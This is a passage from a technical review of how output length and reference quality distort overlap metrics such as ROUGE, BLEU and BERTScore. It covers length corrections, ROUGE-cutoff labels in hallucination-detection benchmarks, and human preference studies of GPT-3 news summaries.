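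Schumann and colleagues report each system's average length and compare systems only within the same length bracket, without adjusting the scores. Their main results use three brackets: about 8 words, about 10 words, and half the length of the source sentence. Their own summariser can enter every bracket because it searches for the best selection of exactly n words from the source sentence. Trained only on articles, it scores 23.1 on ROUGE-1 at 8 words, 24.4 at 10 words and 25.6 at half the source length, so a single table without brackets would make it look like three systems of different quality.

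Comparing systems within length brackets works only if the brackets are narrow. In the 10-word bracket, one earlier system averages 10.8 words and scores 27.3, and another averages 9.3 words and scores 26.5. If scores rise steadily between the measured lengths, copying the opening words of the source sentence also gains about 0.8 points from 9.3 to 10.8 words, which is the whole gap between the two systems.

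A bracket also requires every system to write to a set length, and truncating the output of those that can't puts them at a disadvantage. Liu, Zhang and Mou (2022), in *A Character-Level Length-Control Algorithm for Non-Autoregressive Sentence Summarization*, limited headlines to 50 characters and truncated the other systems' outputs to fit. Their own model scored about 3 ROUGE points higher when its decoding accounted for the limit than when they truncated its ordinary output.

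With prompted models, an evaluator can create a bracket by choosing references of similar length. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, kept only articles whose reference has 95 to 105 words and asked each model for about 100 words before computing ROUGE and BLEU. Because the same request suits every article, the prompt reveals nothing about a particular reference. However, this selection left only 286 of 2,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and 276 of 2,000 how-to articles, and the results apply only to summaries of that length.

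### Predicting the score at the reference length

Guo and Vosoughi tried to estimate what each output would have scored if it had been as long as its reference. They did this separately for 14 metrics, because length affects them differently. In their shuffled test, the scores of 13 metrics rose with length on at least one of three datasets. BERTScore fell on all three, by 0.4 to 1.1 points per ten percentiles of length, so a correction that suits ROUGE-1 would worsen BERTScore's length bias.

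The estimates come from a Bayesian network, which records how often combinations of values occur and uses these frequencies to predict one value from the others. The values here are the system that wrote the summary, the score, and the lengths of the article, the reference and the summary. Guo and Vosoughi sort each length into ten bins so that the network can fit a curve that rises and then falls.

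For each summary they make two predictions: ŝg, the expected score at the summary's actual length, and ŝr, the expected score if the summary had the length of the reference. With s as the score the summary really received, the adjusted score is:

s(adjusted) = s − α × s × (ŝg − ŝr) / ŝg

The scale factor α sets how much of the predicted difference to remove. It is included because the difference partly reflects quality, since longer summaries may really be better.

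The text of the paper gives a different formula, in which the difference is divided by ŝr instead of ŝg. Suppose a summary scores 0.44, and the network predicts 0.40 at its actual length and 0.30 at the reference length. With α = 1, the equation gives 0.33 and the version in the text gives 0.29. The equation is almost certainly right, because with α = 1 it reduces to s × ŝr / ŝg, which rescales the score from one length to the other. With the same α, the version in the text would produce negative scores whenever the predicted score at the actual length was more than double the one at the reference length. With the best-performing α, 1/4, the two versions give 0.41 and 0.40, so the discrepancy probably has little effect on the published results.

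The formula for the expected score has a similar mistake. As printed, it weights each possible score by the joint probability of that score and those lengths. It should use the probability of the score given the lengths. Otherwise, summaries of a rare length get low predicted scores just because that length is rare. Anyone using the method should work from the published code.

To test the adjustment, Guo and Vosoughi ranked 14 summarisation systems by each metric and by human ratings of 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries per system. They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how closely each metric's ranking agreed with the human one. They compared their network with a linear regression that makes the same two predictions, and with the random baseline of Sun and colleagues.

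| Metric | Unadjusted | Bayesian network | Linear regression | Random baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| chrF | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The network lowered agreement with the human ranking for one of the 14 metrics, compared with five for the random baseline. That metric was ROUGE-1, which most of the evidence on length concerns. The simpler linear regression did better than the network for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

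Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, so each pair that changes order moves the correlation by about 0.02. The network's drop in correlation on ROUGE-1 comes from about three pairs, and the random baseline's from about five. The gain on chrF, about 13 pairs, is harder to attribute to chance. But Guo and Vosoughi chose the best of nine α values using the same human ratings that they used to measure the improvement, so it looks somewhat larger than it would be on new systems.

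They also used ratings of coherence to measure overall quality. Coherence is how well the sentences of a summary fit together, and a coherent summary can still leave out the main point. Overlap metrics count shared content, so ratings of content would have been a better test of a correction to ROUGE. The low agreement for ROUGE-L, 0.12 before and after every adjustment, may be due more to this choice than to length.

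### A floor from another question's references

Random sentences can only be drawn from a source text, but Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, used a baseline that needs no source. They collected questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, such as "What is the least stressful job?", and the replies people had posted. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered 11,528 of the questions after being told to keep each answer under 50 words.

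The references for each question are all its direct replies, 14 for the median question. An answer's ROUGE, BLEU or BERTScore is its highest score against any one reply. Krishnappa and colleagues then reassigned each answer to a different question and scored it again. The answers keep their length and style and lose only their connection to the question, so the second score is a floor, the overlap that unrelated text of the same kind achieves.

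ROUGE-1 has a high floor. It averages about 23.5 for real answers and 15.2 for misassigned ones, so about 65% of the score needs no relevant content. For ROUGE-2 the averages are 6.2 and 1.5, or about 24%. BERTScore F1 has the smallest gap, with real answers at 85.3 to 86.6 and a floor of 84.3, so a reader could easily mistake a score of 86 for a strong result.

The floor also differs between models, because longer answers match more common words in unrelated replies. The table rounds the floors to whole points, so its last column is approximate.

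| Model | Average words | ROUGE-1 | Floor | Points above the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 23.7 | 13 | 11 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 25.1 | 15 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 23.3 | 16 | 7 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 22.2 | 16 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 23.4 | 17 | 6 |

Qwen and Llama are 0.3 points apart on plain ROUGE-1 and about 4 points apart once the floor is subtracted. The subtraction corrects for the common words that long answers match by chance, but it doesn't show that Qwen's answers are better. Many Reddit replies are only a few words long, and a one-line answer is more likely to nearly reproduce one of them. The floor doesn't include that advantage, because an unrelated short answer rarely comes close to reproducing a reply.

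Krishnappa and colleagues also had three language models judge 1,000 questions. The judges rated the real answers far above the misassigned ones, but found almost no difference between the five models in how well the answers reflected the replies.

### Removing the part of a score that length predicts

The same study used a residual method like that of Vashurin and colleagues to compare models. It uses Cohen's d, which here is the difference between two models' average scores divided by the standard deviation of their paired differences. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

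BERTScore precision seemed to separate the five models best, with a largest d of 0.63. It measures how well each token in a model's answer matches something in the reference reply, so extra words tend to lower it. It ranked Qwen first, then Falcon, then Mistral, with Granite and Llama almost level at the end, which is also the order of their average answer lengths from shortest to longest.

Krishnappa and colleagues pooled the scores of all five models, fitted one straight line to predict score from answer length, and subtracted the predicted score from each actual score. BERTScore precision now had a largest d of only 0.09, down from 0.63, and BERTScore F1 dropped to 0.11 from 0.53, so nearly all of these metrics' apparent ability to rank the models came from length. MoverScore, which measures how far the words of one text have to move in a space of meanings to become the other, fell only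 from 0.37 to 0.34, so its ranking did not come from length.

A line fitted to pooled data can remove real differences in quality along with the effect of length. Suppose one model always writes about 12 words and scores 0.50 on average, and another always writes about 32 words and scores 0.40. The line will pass close to both averages, so subtracting it leaves almost no difference between the models, whether the shorter answers scored higher because they were short or because they were better. The pooled line is vulnerable to this problem when it is fitted to only five models whose average lengths fall into two groups.

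Krishnappa and colleagues chose a single line because a separate line for each model would set every model's average residual to zero. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) uses an intermediate option to correct the scores of LLM judges, a regression with one shared slope for length and a separate constant for each model and method. The slope then comes from comparing longer and shorter outputs of the same model, and the constants keep any real difference between models. This requires each model's outputs to vary in length, as the Reddit answers do.

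The near-total collapse is probably right here, since the models were also hard to separate with LLM judges. But there were no human ratings, and Krishnappa and colleagues point out that a small d can mean either an insensitive metric or models of similar quality.

They recommend reporting the reference lengths and the length ratio, and giving length-residualised scores next to the raw ones if the ratio is above 2. They consider overlap scores easier to interpret as shared content when outputs and references have similar lengths.

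The threshold is a rule of thumb, and it depends on how the ratio is calculated. The average answer in the study is 0.6 to 1.7 times as long as the average reply, and the study describes its references as length-matched on that basis. But calculating a ratio for each pair of answer and reply and then averaging those ratios gives 2.5 to 7.4, because a reply of one or two words produces an enormous ratio. For example, a 20-word answer to replies of 1 and 39 words has a ratio of 1 by the first method and about 10 by the second. An evaluator who applies the threshold should say which ratio it refers to. The ratio of average lengths is less erratic.

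### Which correction suits few-shot outputs?

The table compares the five methods. The last column gives the average length of the outputs in each study relative to the average reference.

| Method | What the evaluator has to assume | Tasks without a source text to sample from | Length ratios in the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divide by the score of random sentences | Random sentences of equal average length are a fair zero point | Not available | 0.8 to 1.5 |
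| Length brackets | Every system can write at the same length | Available | 1 to 1.9 |
| Bayesian adjustment | Each system's scores at other lengths show what it would score at the reference length | Available, with enough scored outputs | CNN/DailyMail systems only, ratios not given |
| Floor from another input's references | References for other inputs are unrelated but similar in style | Available | 0.6 to 1.7 |
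| Length residuals | The effect of length is a straight line, and quality doesn't vary with length between models | Available | 0.6 to 1.7 |

Random source sentences can't provide the floor in translation, where the source is in a different language from the output, or in tasks such as ToTTo and WebNLG, where the source is a table or a list of facts. References from other inputs can be used instead, but the floor is informative only if the inputs differ enough. In E2E, every reference describes a restaurant, so a description of the wrong restaurant would probably share most of its words with the right one. Translation also needs less correction than summarisation because output length varies less, and trimming handles models that don't stop, such as BLOOM.

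None of these studies tested its method against human ratings of few-shot outputs two to three times as long as their references, the case Maynez and colleagues described. The length ratios in the table do not reach that range. The outputs in these studies also stayed on topic throughout, whereas few-shot models often add an invented article or a new exemplar.

In an invented example, the earlier model writes 20 words with 10 matches against a 25-word reference, then adds 40 words with two more matches, and its F1 drops from 0.44 to 0.28. Suppose random sentences from the article match four words at a length of 20 and nine at a length of 60, for F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.21. Dividing the model's F1 by the random F1 at each length gives a normalised score of 2.5 before the extra words and 1.3 after them. Normalisation doesn't recover the quality of the original summary, because it treats all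 60 words as an attempt to summarise the article. Sun and colleagues designed it for systems whose summaries differ in length, and it is a reasonable way to compare those.

Matching random text to the average output length also distorts the normalised score when a few outputs are much too long. In the earlier test set, five such outputs in a hundred lower the mean F1 by about 3%, from 0.44 to 0.43, but raise the average length from 20 words to 29. If random sentences score 0.20 at 29 words, the normalised score falls 16%, from 2.5 to 2.1. Dividing each output's score by that of random text of the same length, then averaging, would limit the effect to those five outputs.

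The Bayesian adjustment could in principle restore the points a model loses by writing too much. If the model stops properly on some inputs and scores 0.44 there, the network can learn that its 60-word outputs lose 0.16 points to length. With α = 1 the adjusted score would return to 0.44, but with the recommended α of 1/4 it would only reach 0.32. If the model never stops at the right length, the network has no examples from which to learn this loss. Guo and Vosoughi also describe the lengths as percentile ranks. If the method matches ranks instead of word counts, it could treat the median output of a model that always writes three times too much as equal in length to the median reference, and so leave its score uncorrected.

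Length residuals work poorly when fine-tuned outputs are 0.8 times the reference length and few-shot outputs are 2.5 times, because F1 rises with length in the first group and falls in the second, so a single straight line describes neither. Scores can't be compared within length brackets either, because the two groups have no lengths in common.

Trimming invented text before applying any of these corrections would bring few-shot outputs closer to the conditions in which researchers have tested the corrections. The BLOOM experiments suggest that a simple rule can remove most of the invented text when it has a recognisable form. The remaining text is mostly elaboration on the right subject, and random sentences from the same article are a much fairer baseline for that than for an invented story about snow.

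## What goes wrong when an overlap score decides whether an answer is correct?

Researchers who study hallucination detection often use an overlap score to decide whether an answer is correct. A hallucination is a false answer that a language model states as if it were true, and a detector is a method for flagging such answers without seeing the reference. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers were false. Checking thousands by hand is slow, so they use questions with short reference answers, compute the ROUGE-L F1 of each response, and count the response as correct if the score exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.3 or 0.5. They then report the detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as less suspicious than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

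Later papers usually credit the 0.3 rule to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), whose *Semantic Uncertainty* proposed a detector called semantic entropy. It samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. *Semantic Density* (2024) also uses 0.3, while *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists three other detector papers that use 0.5. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) still uses fixed cut-offs, counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.7 or its BLEURT score exceeds 0.5.

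### How long a correct answer can be

Since a response of c words that contains the whole r-word reference has an F1 of 2r / (c + r), it reaches a cut-off t only if c is at most r(2/t − 1), which gives these limits:

| Words in the reference | Longest answer that reaches 0.3 | Longest that reaches 0.5 | Longest that reaches 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 56 | 30 | 18 |

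With a three-word reference, an answer that contains the whole reference scores exactly 0.30 if it is 17 words long and exactly 0.50 if it is 9 words long. If a rule requires a score above the cut-off, as the 0.3 rule does, the longest answer it accepts is one word shorter, which is 16 words at 0.3 and 8 words at 0.5.

The LLM judge prompt in *The Illusion of Progress* includes a model answer about who plays Iron Man as an example of a correct response. The answer names Robert Downey Jr., the role and the film series in 17 words, counting "Stark/Iron" as two. It scores exactly 0.30 against the reference "Robert Downey Jr.", so the 0.3 rule rejects it. Another example in the paper, a 12-word sentence that correctly dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813, scores 0.15 against the reference "1813".

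Short wrong answers can pass. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against "24 episodes", because one of its two words matches.

A single cut-off can't suit every dataset, because the right value depends on the length of the reference and how long the model's answers tend to be. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives this as a reason to use an LLM judge instead. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) chose its cut-offs more carefully, using 200 hand-labelled answers with scores strictly between 0 and 1. It settled on 0.7 to 0.9 so that the rule would catch at least 90% of the wrong answers. Cut-offs this high suit models that answer in a few words, but would reject nearly every full-sentence answer.

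*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) defends ROUGE-L labels for datasets with short correct answers. It compares ROUGE-L to an examiner looking for key words in short exam answers, and recommends other methods for long outputs. But the comparison fits recall better than F1, because F1 penalises each extra word and such an examiner doesn't.

### ROUGE labels against human ones

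*The Illusion of Progress* tests the 0.3 rule on two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with zero and with five examples in the prompt. The questions come from NQ-Open (3,610 Google searches), TriviaQA (3,842 trivia questions) and SQuAD (4,150 questions about Wikipedia passages, asked without the passage). Every prompt included the instruction to answer "as briefly as possible", but the models often did not follow it.

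Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. Treating a wrong answer as the thing to detect, the ROUGE rule had a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.96. An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, had the same recall and a precision of 0.74. (One passage of the paper's text credits ROUGE with high precision, but the table and the abstract show the opposite.)

Only one set of counts fits the published figures. The annotators found 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones. The ROUGE rule rejected 167 answers, 100 of which were right, and accepted only three wrong ones. The judge rejected 91, 24 of which were right. Almost all of the rule's errors on this sample were rejections of correct answers, and the paper identifies the length penalty as the most frequent cause.

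These counts exaggerate how often the rule fails, because the researchers picked the sample to include many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Chance-corrected agreement with the annotators was 0.14 for ROUGE and 0.72 for the judge, but neither number estimates agreement over the whole dataset.

ROUGE does better when all the answers are compared. With no exemplars, the raw ROUGE score separated answers that the judge accepted from those it rejected with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, better than BLEU, BERTScore and two metrics designed to check factual consistency. ROUGE-L therefore ranks one model's answers fairly well, and much of the problem comes from applying a fixed cut-off to the scores.

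### Why the labels flatter some detectors

Random label mistakes would make every detector look worse without favouring any of them. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that mistakes independent of a detector's scores only add noise and pull its AUROC towards 0.5. But if the mistakes and the detector's scores both depend on length, the AUROC is biased and the ranking of detectors can change.

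Many detectors depend on answer length, such as those that treat a low probability for the whole answer as a warning sign. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal representations vary across several answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, it correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

The table shows average AUROC over the three question sets with no exemplars. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were under the model, on average. The detector in the first row uses only the number of tokens in the answer.

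| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |

Counting tokens beats every other detector in the table for both models under ROUGE labels, but under the judge's labels it is the worst for Llama and the second worst for Mistral. It did well under ROUGE because it predicted which answers were too long to be marked correct.

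Among published detectors, perplexity had the largest fall, from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on NQ-Open. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, but it divides by the lower value, and the drop relative to the starting value is 31%. Both percentages understate the problem, because 0.584 is only just above 0.5, the score for guessing. Some results improved under the judge's labels, such as semantic entropy for Llama on TriviaQA, which rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

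Answer length does give some information about whether an answer is correct. With five exemplars, Mistral's wrong answers also tended to be longer under the judge's labels, and length alone reached an average AUROC of 0.693, about the same as Eigenscore (0.694) and below semantic entropy (0.732). A detector that works partly by measuring length therefore has some value, but testing it with ROUGE labels greatly overstates that value.

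A repetition experiment in the same paper separates length from content. The researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers and recomputed the AUROC, under ROUGE labels, of a detector that the paper doesn't name. On NQ-Open the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 with one repetition, 0.955 with two and 0.964 with four, and it also rose on the other two question sets. This can happen because repetition can push an answer's ROUGE score below the cut-off. An eight-word answer that contains a three-word reference scores 0.55. Repeated once it scores 0.32, and repeated twice it scores 0.22 and is labelled incorrect, although it still makes the same claim.

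Santilli and colleagues reached similar conclusions with four models, four question-answering datasets and eight detectors. Detectors based only on length did well with labels from overlap metrics but came last with labels from LLM judges. On 450 answers with human labels, the best cut-off for ROUGE-L F1 varied with the task and with how much the model wrote, and a badly chosen cut-off gave nearly every answer the same label.

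In their comparison, ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1 agreed with the annotators better than any other overlap score, though less well than the LLM judges. This rule accepts an answer of any length, but only if it contains every word of the reference in order. It would accept the long answers about Iron Man and *Pride and Prejudice* and reject "23 episodes". It would also accept a response that lists several candidate answers, as long as the right one is among them.

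### What exemplars change

Exemplars show a model that the expected answer is a few words long. The five exemplars in *The Illusion of Progress* include "Paris" for the capital of France and "Seven" for the number of continents. The table shows the share of answers marked correct under each kind of label.

| Model and questions | ROUGE, no exemplars | ROUGE, five exemplars | Judge, no exemplars | Judge, five exemplars |
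| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 7.8% | 20.9% | 39.0% | 35.8% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 29.0% | 53.8% | 64.8% | 69.7% |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 24.2% | 28.1% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 58.8% | 63.7% | 71.1% | 69.4% |

Exemplars nearly tripled Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open when ROUGE decided which answers were correct, but accuracy fell slightly under the judge's labels. Almost all of the apparent gain comes from answers becoming short enough to pass the 0.3 cut-off, so a researcher who used this rule to measure the benefit of few-shot prompting would mostly measure a change of format.

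Llama's 14-point fall on NQ-Open has a different cause. Its refusals rose from 139 to 692, or from 4% to 19% of the questions, and the judge labels a refusal as wrong.

Detectors' AUROCs under ROUGE labels and under the judge's labels also move closer together when answers are shorter. With exemplars, the gap for Eigenscore shrank from 0.16 to 0.07 on Mistral and from 0.08 to under 0.02 on Llama. On Mistral, the gap for the length-only detector shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, and the gap for perplexity only from 0.17 to 0.14. Prompting with exemplars is therefore worth doing before applying a cut-off, but it does not make ROUGE labels reliable for a model as wordy as Mistral.

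### Agreeing with the reference and being true

Even a label without length bias may measure the wrong thing. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two criteria. The first counts an answer as a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. The second counts it as one only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false detail. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, the capital of France" is fine by the second criterion, and "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination by both. The criteria give different labels when a model adds something true that a short reference leaves out.

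To compare automatic labels with human ones, the researchers collected answers from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to 300 questions. The questions came in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). One annotator labelled all 900 answers by the second criterion, looking up facts when the reference answer didn't settle the matter. A second annotator labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90%. Both counted refusals and vague answers as acceptable unless they contained a false claim, which differs from the rule in *The Illusion of Progress*. By this standard, 499 answers were acceptable and 401 were hallucinations.

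The table adds up the errors for all three models. Of the two prompts for LLM judges, the "reference" prompt tells the judge to flag any claim the reference doesn't support, while the "facts" prompt tells it that true additions are acceptable.

| Source of the label | Acceptable answers rejected (of 499) | Hallucinations accepted (of 401) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L, tuned cut-off | 63 (13%) | 195 (49%) |
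| BERTScore, tuned cut-off | 146 (29%) | 123 (31%) |
| GPT-5.4, reference prompt | 381 (76%) | 4 (1%) |
| GPT-5.4, facts prompt | 76 (15%) | 47 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reference prompt | 84 (17%) | 43 (11%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, facts prompt | 54 (11%) | 58 (14%) |
| Llama 3 8B, reference prompt | 216 (43%) | 108 (27%) |
| Llama 3 8B, facts prompt | 26 (5%) | 260 (65%) |

ROUGE-L errs in the opposite direction here from the 0.3 rule in *The Illusion of Progress*, because the researchers tuned the cut-off to agree with the annotator. The best values were 0.06 for Llama's answers, 0.07 for Gemma's and 0.03 for Mistral's. They were this low because the answers were long, and only a very low cut-off accepts a long correct answer.

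A cut-off as low as 0.03 accepts almost anything. A 50-word answer passes against a three-word reference if the two share a single word, because it scores 2/53, or 0.038. One question asks for J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, and the reference is "The Catcher in the Rye". A 50-word answer that named a different novel would very probably contain "the", "in" and "the" in that order. It would then score 0.11 and pass all three tuned cut-offs. Raising the cut-off to exclude such answers would also reject correct ones of the same length. No cut-off avoids both errors, and even the best ones gave a chance-corrected agreement with the annotator of only 0.40 to 0.48.

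ROUGE-L also fails to detect the kind of error the annotators were looking for in long answers. An answer that gives the right name and then a false date still contains the reference, and the false date lowers its score no more than a true date would.

Replacing ROUGE with an LLM judge does not always help. In the table, GPT-5.4 with the reference prompt rejected three-quarters of the acceptable answers, a worse result than ROUGE-L with a tuned cut-off, and the facts prompt corrected most of this. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar labels under both prompts. Llama 3 8B rejected too many answers with the reference prompt, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the hallucinations with the facts prompt. A further experiment with GPT-5-mini varied the criterion and the amount of detail in the prompt separately, and the criterion accounted for most of the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore advise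 researchers to state the criterion they intend and check any judge against a small set of human labels.

Another experiment shows how much of the judges' error comes from elaboration. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had a model delete everything except the direct answer, without changing or adding a word. They kept 138 after human review. The median length fell from 51 words to 12. GPT-5-mini with the reference prompt wrongly rejected 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones.

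The same deletion would help a ROUGE label simply by shortening the answer. A 51-word answer cannot reach 0.3 unless the reference has at least nine words, while a 12-word answer that contains a three-word reference scores 0.4.

Long answers remain harder to label even with the better prompt. Under the facts prompt, the three judges that agreed best with the annotator still disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A long answer makes more claims, and one false detail is enough to change its label. More than a quarter of the 900 answers hit the token cap and stopped mid-sentence. The two annotators also agreed less often on these, so the judges' mistakes don't account for all of the disagreement.

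## At equal length, does a higher overlap score mean a better output?

Even at equal length, the better of two outputs can score lower. The reference may be a poor summary, so matching it doesn't make an output good, or a good output may give the same content in different words. Suppose the reference is again "the city council approved a new bridge over the river". The output "councillors have backed plans for another crossing over the river" reports the same decision in the same number of words and has a ROUGE-1 of 0.30. The output "the city council rejected a new bridge over the river" gets the decision wrong and scores 0.90.

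To find out how often overlap and quality come apart in practice, researchers have to ask people which outputs they prefer.

### GPT-3 against fine-tuned models in 2022

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems. GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) received only an instruction to summarise the article in a given number of sentences, with no exemplars. BRIO was a fine-tuned model with the best ROUGE scores of its time, and T0 was a model trained on many tasks written as prompts, including these summarisation datasets. For each of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, three crowd workers read all three summaries and picked the best and the worst. The researchers asked the workers what they would like to see when browsing the web, and did not define a good summary.

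The ROUGE scores come from different articles, 500 from each of the older test sets. The table pairs the BBC votes with XSum, which consists of BBC articles. The reference summaries average 46 words for CNN and 23 for XSum.

| Source and system | Articles on which it was voted best | ROUGE-L F1 | Words (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN, GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 68 |
| CNN, BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 58 |
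| CNN, T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 40 |
| BBC, GPT-3 | 57% | 20.6 | 28 |
| BBC, BRIO | 20% | 41.0 | 20 |
| BBC, T0 | 30% | 35.8 | 20 |

(Workers could pick more than one summary, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

Readers ranked GPT-3 first on both sources, even though it had the lowest ROUGE-L scores. Earlier work had treated a gap of five or more ROUGE points as a reliable sign of human preference, but here GPT-3 scored 7 points below BRIO on one source and 20 points below on the other.

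Length explains only part of the gap between BRIO's and GPT-3's scores. On XSum, BRIO's score at about 20 words corresponds to roughly nine matching words. If GPT-3 had matched the same nine and none of its extra words had matched, it would have scored about 35. Length therefore accounts for at most 6 of the 20 points, and the rest is because GPT-3 matched about five words instead of nine. By the same calculation, length accounts for at most 2.6 of the 6.7 points on CNN. These are rough estimates, since the lengths come from the 2022 articles and the scores from the older ones.

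GPT-3 could also have won votes because its summaries were longer, by an average of nine words over the next best system's. Goyal and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 won by more votes on the articles where its length advantage was larger. The correlation was 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for BBC, so length probably had only a minor influence.

The BBC result is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general than it seems. In XSum, each article's opening sentence is removed from the input and used as the reference. BRIO, trained on such pairs, produced very poor output for about 30% of the complete BBC articles, and the researchers replaced those summaries by hand. BRIO's replacements often contained factual errors, which it had learned from flawed references.

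### When the reference is the weaker summary

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowd workers rate the reference summaries alongside the models' summaries. The summaries covered 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum. Three workers marked whether each summary was faithful to the article and rated its relevance and coherence from 1 to 5.

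| Summaries | Faithful, CNN/DailyMail | Relevance, CNN/DailyMail | Faithful, XSum | Relevance, XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset references | 84% | 3.94 | 37% | 3.00 |
| BRIO | 94% | 4.40 | 58% | 3.89 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, no exemplars | 99% | 4.60 | 97% | 4.28 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, five exemplars | 98% | 4.49 | 77% | 4.33 |

Workers rated the references below most of the systems. On XSum the references can easily mention facts that the shortened article doesn't contain. The CNN/DailyMail references were originally bullet points beside the article and read badly as a paragraph.

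Giving GPT-3 five XSum references as exemplars reduced its share of faithful summaries from 97% to 77%. Exemplars can teach a model the dataset's faults along with its length and style, and ROUGE will not detect those faults if the references share them.

Poor references also affect how well ROUGE ranks a group of systems. On XSum, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27 with the original references. Zhang and colleagues then paid six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail in about 50 words, with three writers per article. Using these summaries as references made the XSum correlation clearly positive. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation between ROUGE-L and relevance was already 0.72 with the original references, which were at least fairly relevant.

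Even at equal length, ROUGE-L scored fine-tuned models too highly relative to prompted ones. Among prompted models alone, a ROUGE-L gap of more than five points usually meant better human ratings.

### Good summaries in different words

The summaries by freelance writers allowed a comparison at equal length. GPT-3 tended to exceed length limits, so the researchers asked for 25 words to get about 50. Its summaries averaged 52.0 words and the writers' 53.2. Six annotators compared 100 pairs and as a group showed no preference. They judged the writers' summaries to contain more facts only 51.1% of the time.

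About 92% of the words in GPT-3's summaries also appeared in the article, in copied runs averaging 12 words, compared with 81% and 2 words for the writers' summaries. A reference in either style would probably give higher scores to outputs in the same style, although annotators liked both equally overall. Individual annotators had steady preferences, but agreement between them was barely above chance (0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

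*References Matter* (2025) measures how much the choice of reference affects the scores. It uses three datasets with several human summaries per text and scores each human summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L was 28.5 on news from CNN/DailyMail, 27.5 on texts from 12 genres and 24.9 on very short news summaries. BRIO's 31.4 on CNN is higher than all three. The comparison is loose because the articles and references differ, but it suggests that summaries from a model fine-tuned to imitate one kind of reference can resemble that reference more closely than competent people's summaries resemble each other.

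For a single news article, the ROUGE-1 scores of the human summaries varied by about 35 points, while those of all the model outputs varied by less than 20. Part of the human variation must come from length, since people were free to write more or less.

The same paper then tests whether this matters for rankings. The researchers drew one reference per article at random, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. Under ROUGE and BLEU, the rankings agreed only weakly or moderately on two of the three datasets, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. On the very short news summaries, limited to 75 characters, every metric gave stable rankings. The trained metric BLEURT was steadier with a single reference. When each output was given its highest score over all the references, ROUGE needed five to ten references per news article to become as stable as BERTScore was with one.

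*Not too long do read* (2025) reports that different people's very short summaries of the same scientific paper overlap more with each other than with language models' summaries, as measured by BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. A high overlap score can therefore be a sign of human-like wording, which readers may or may not value.

### Raters who see the reference and raters who don't

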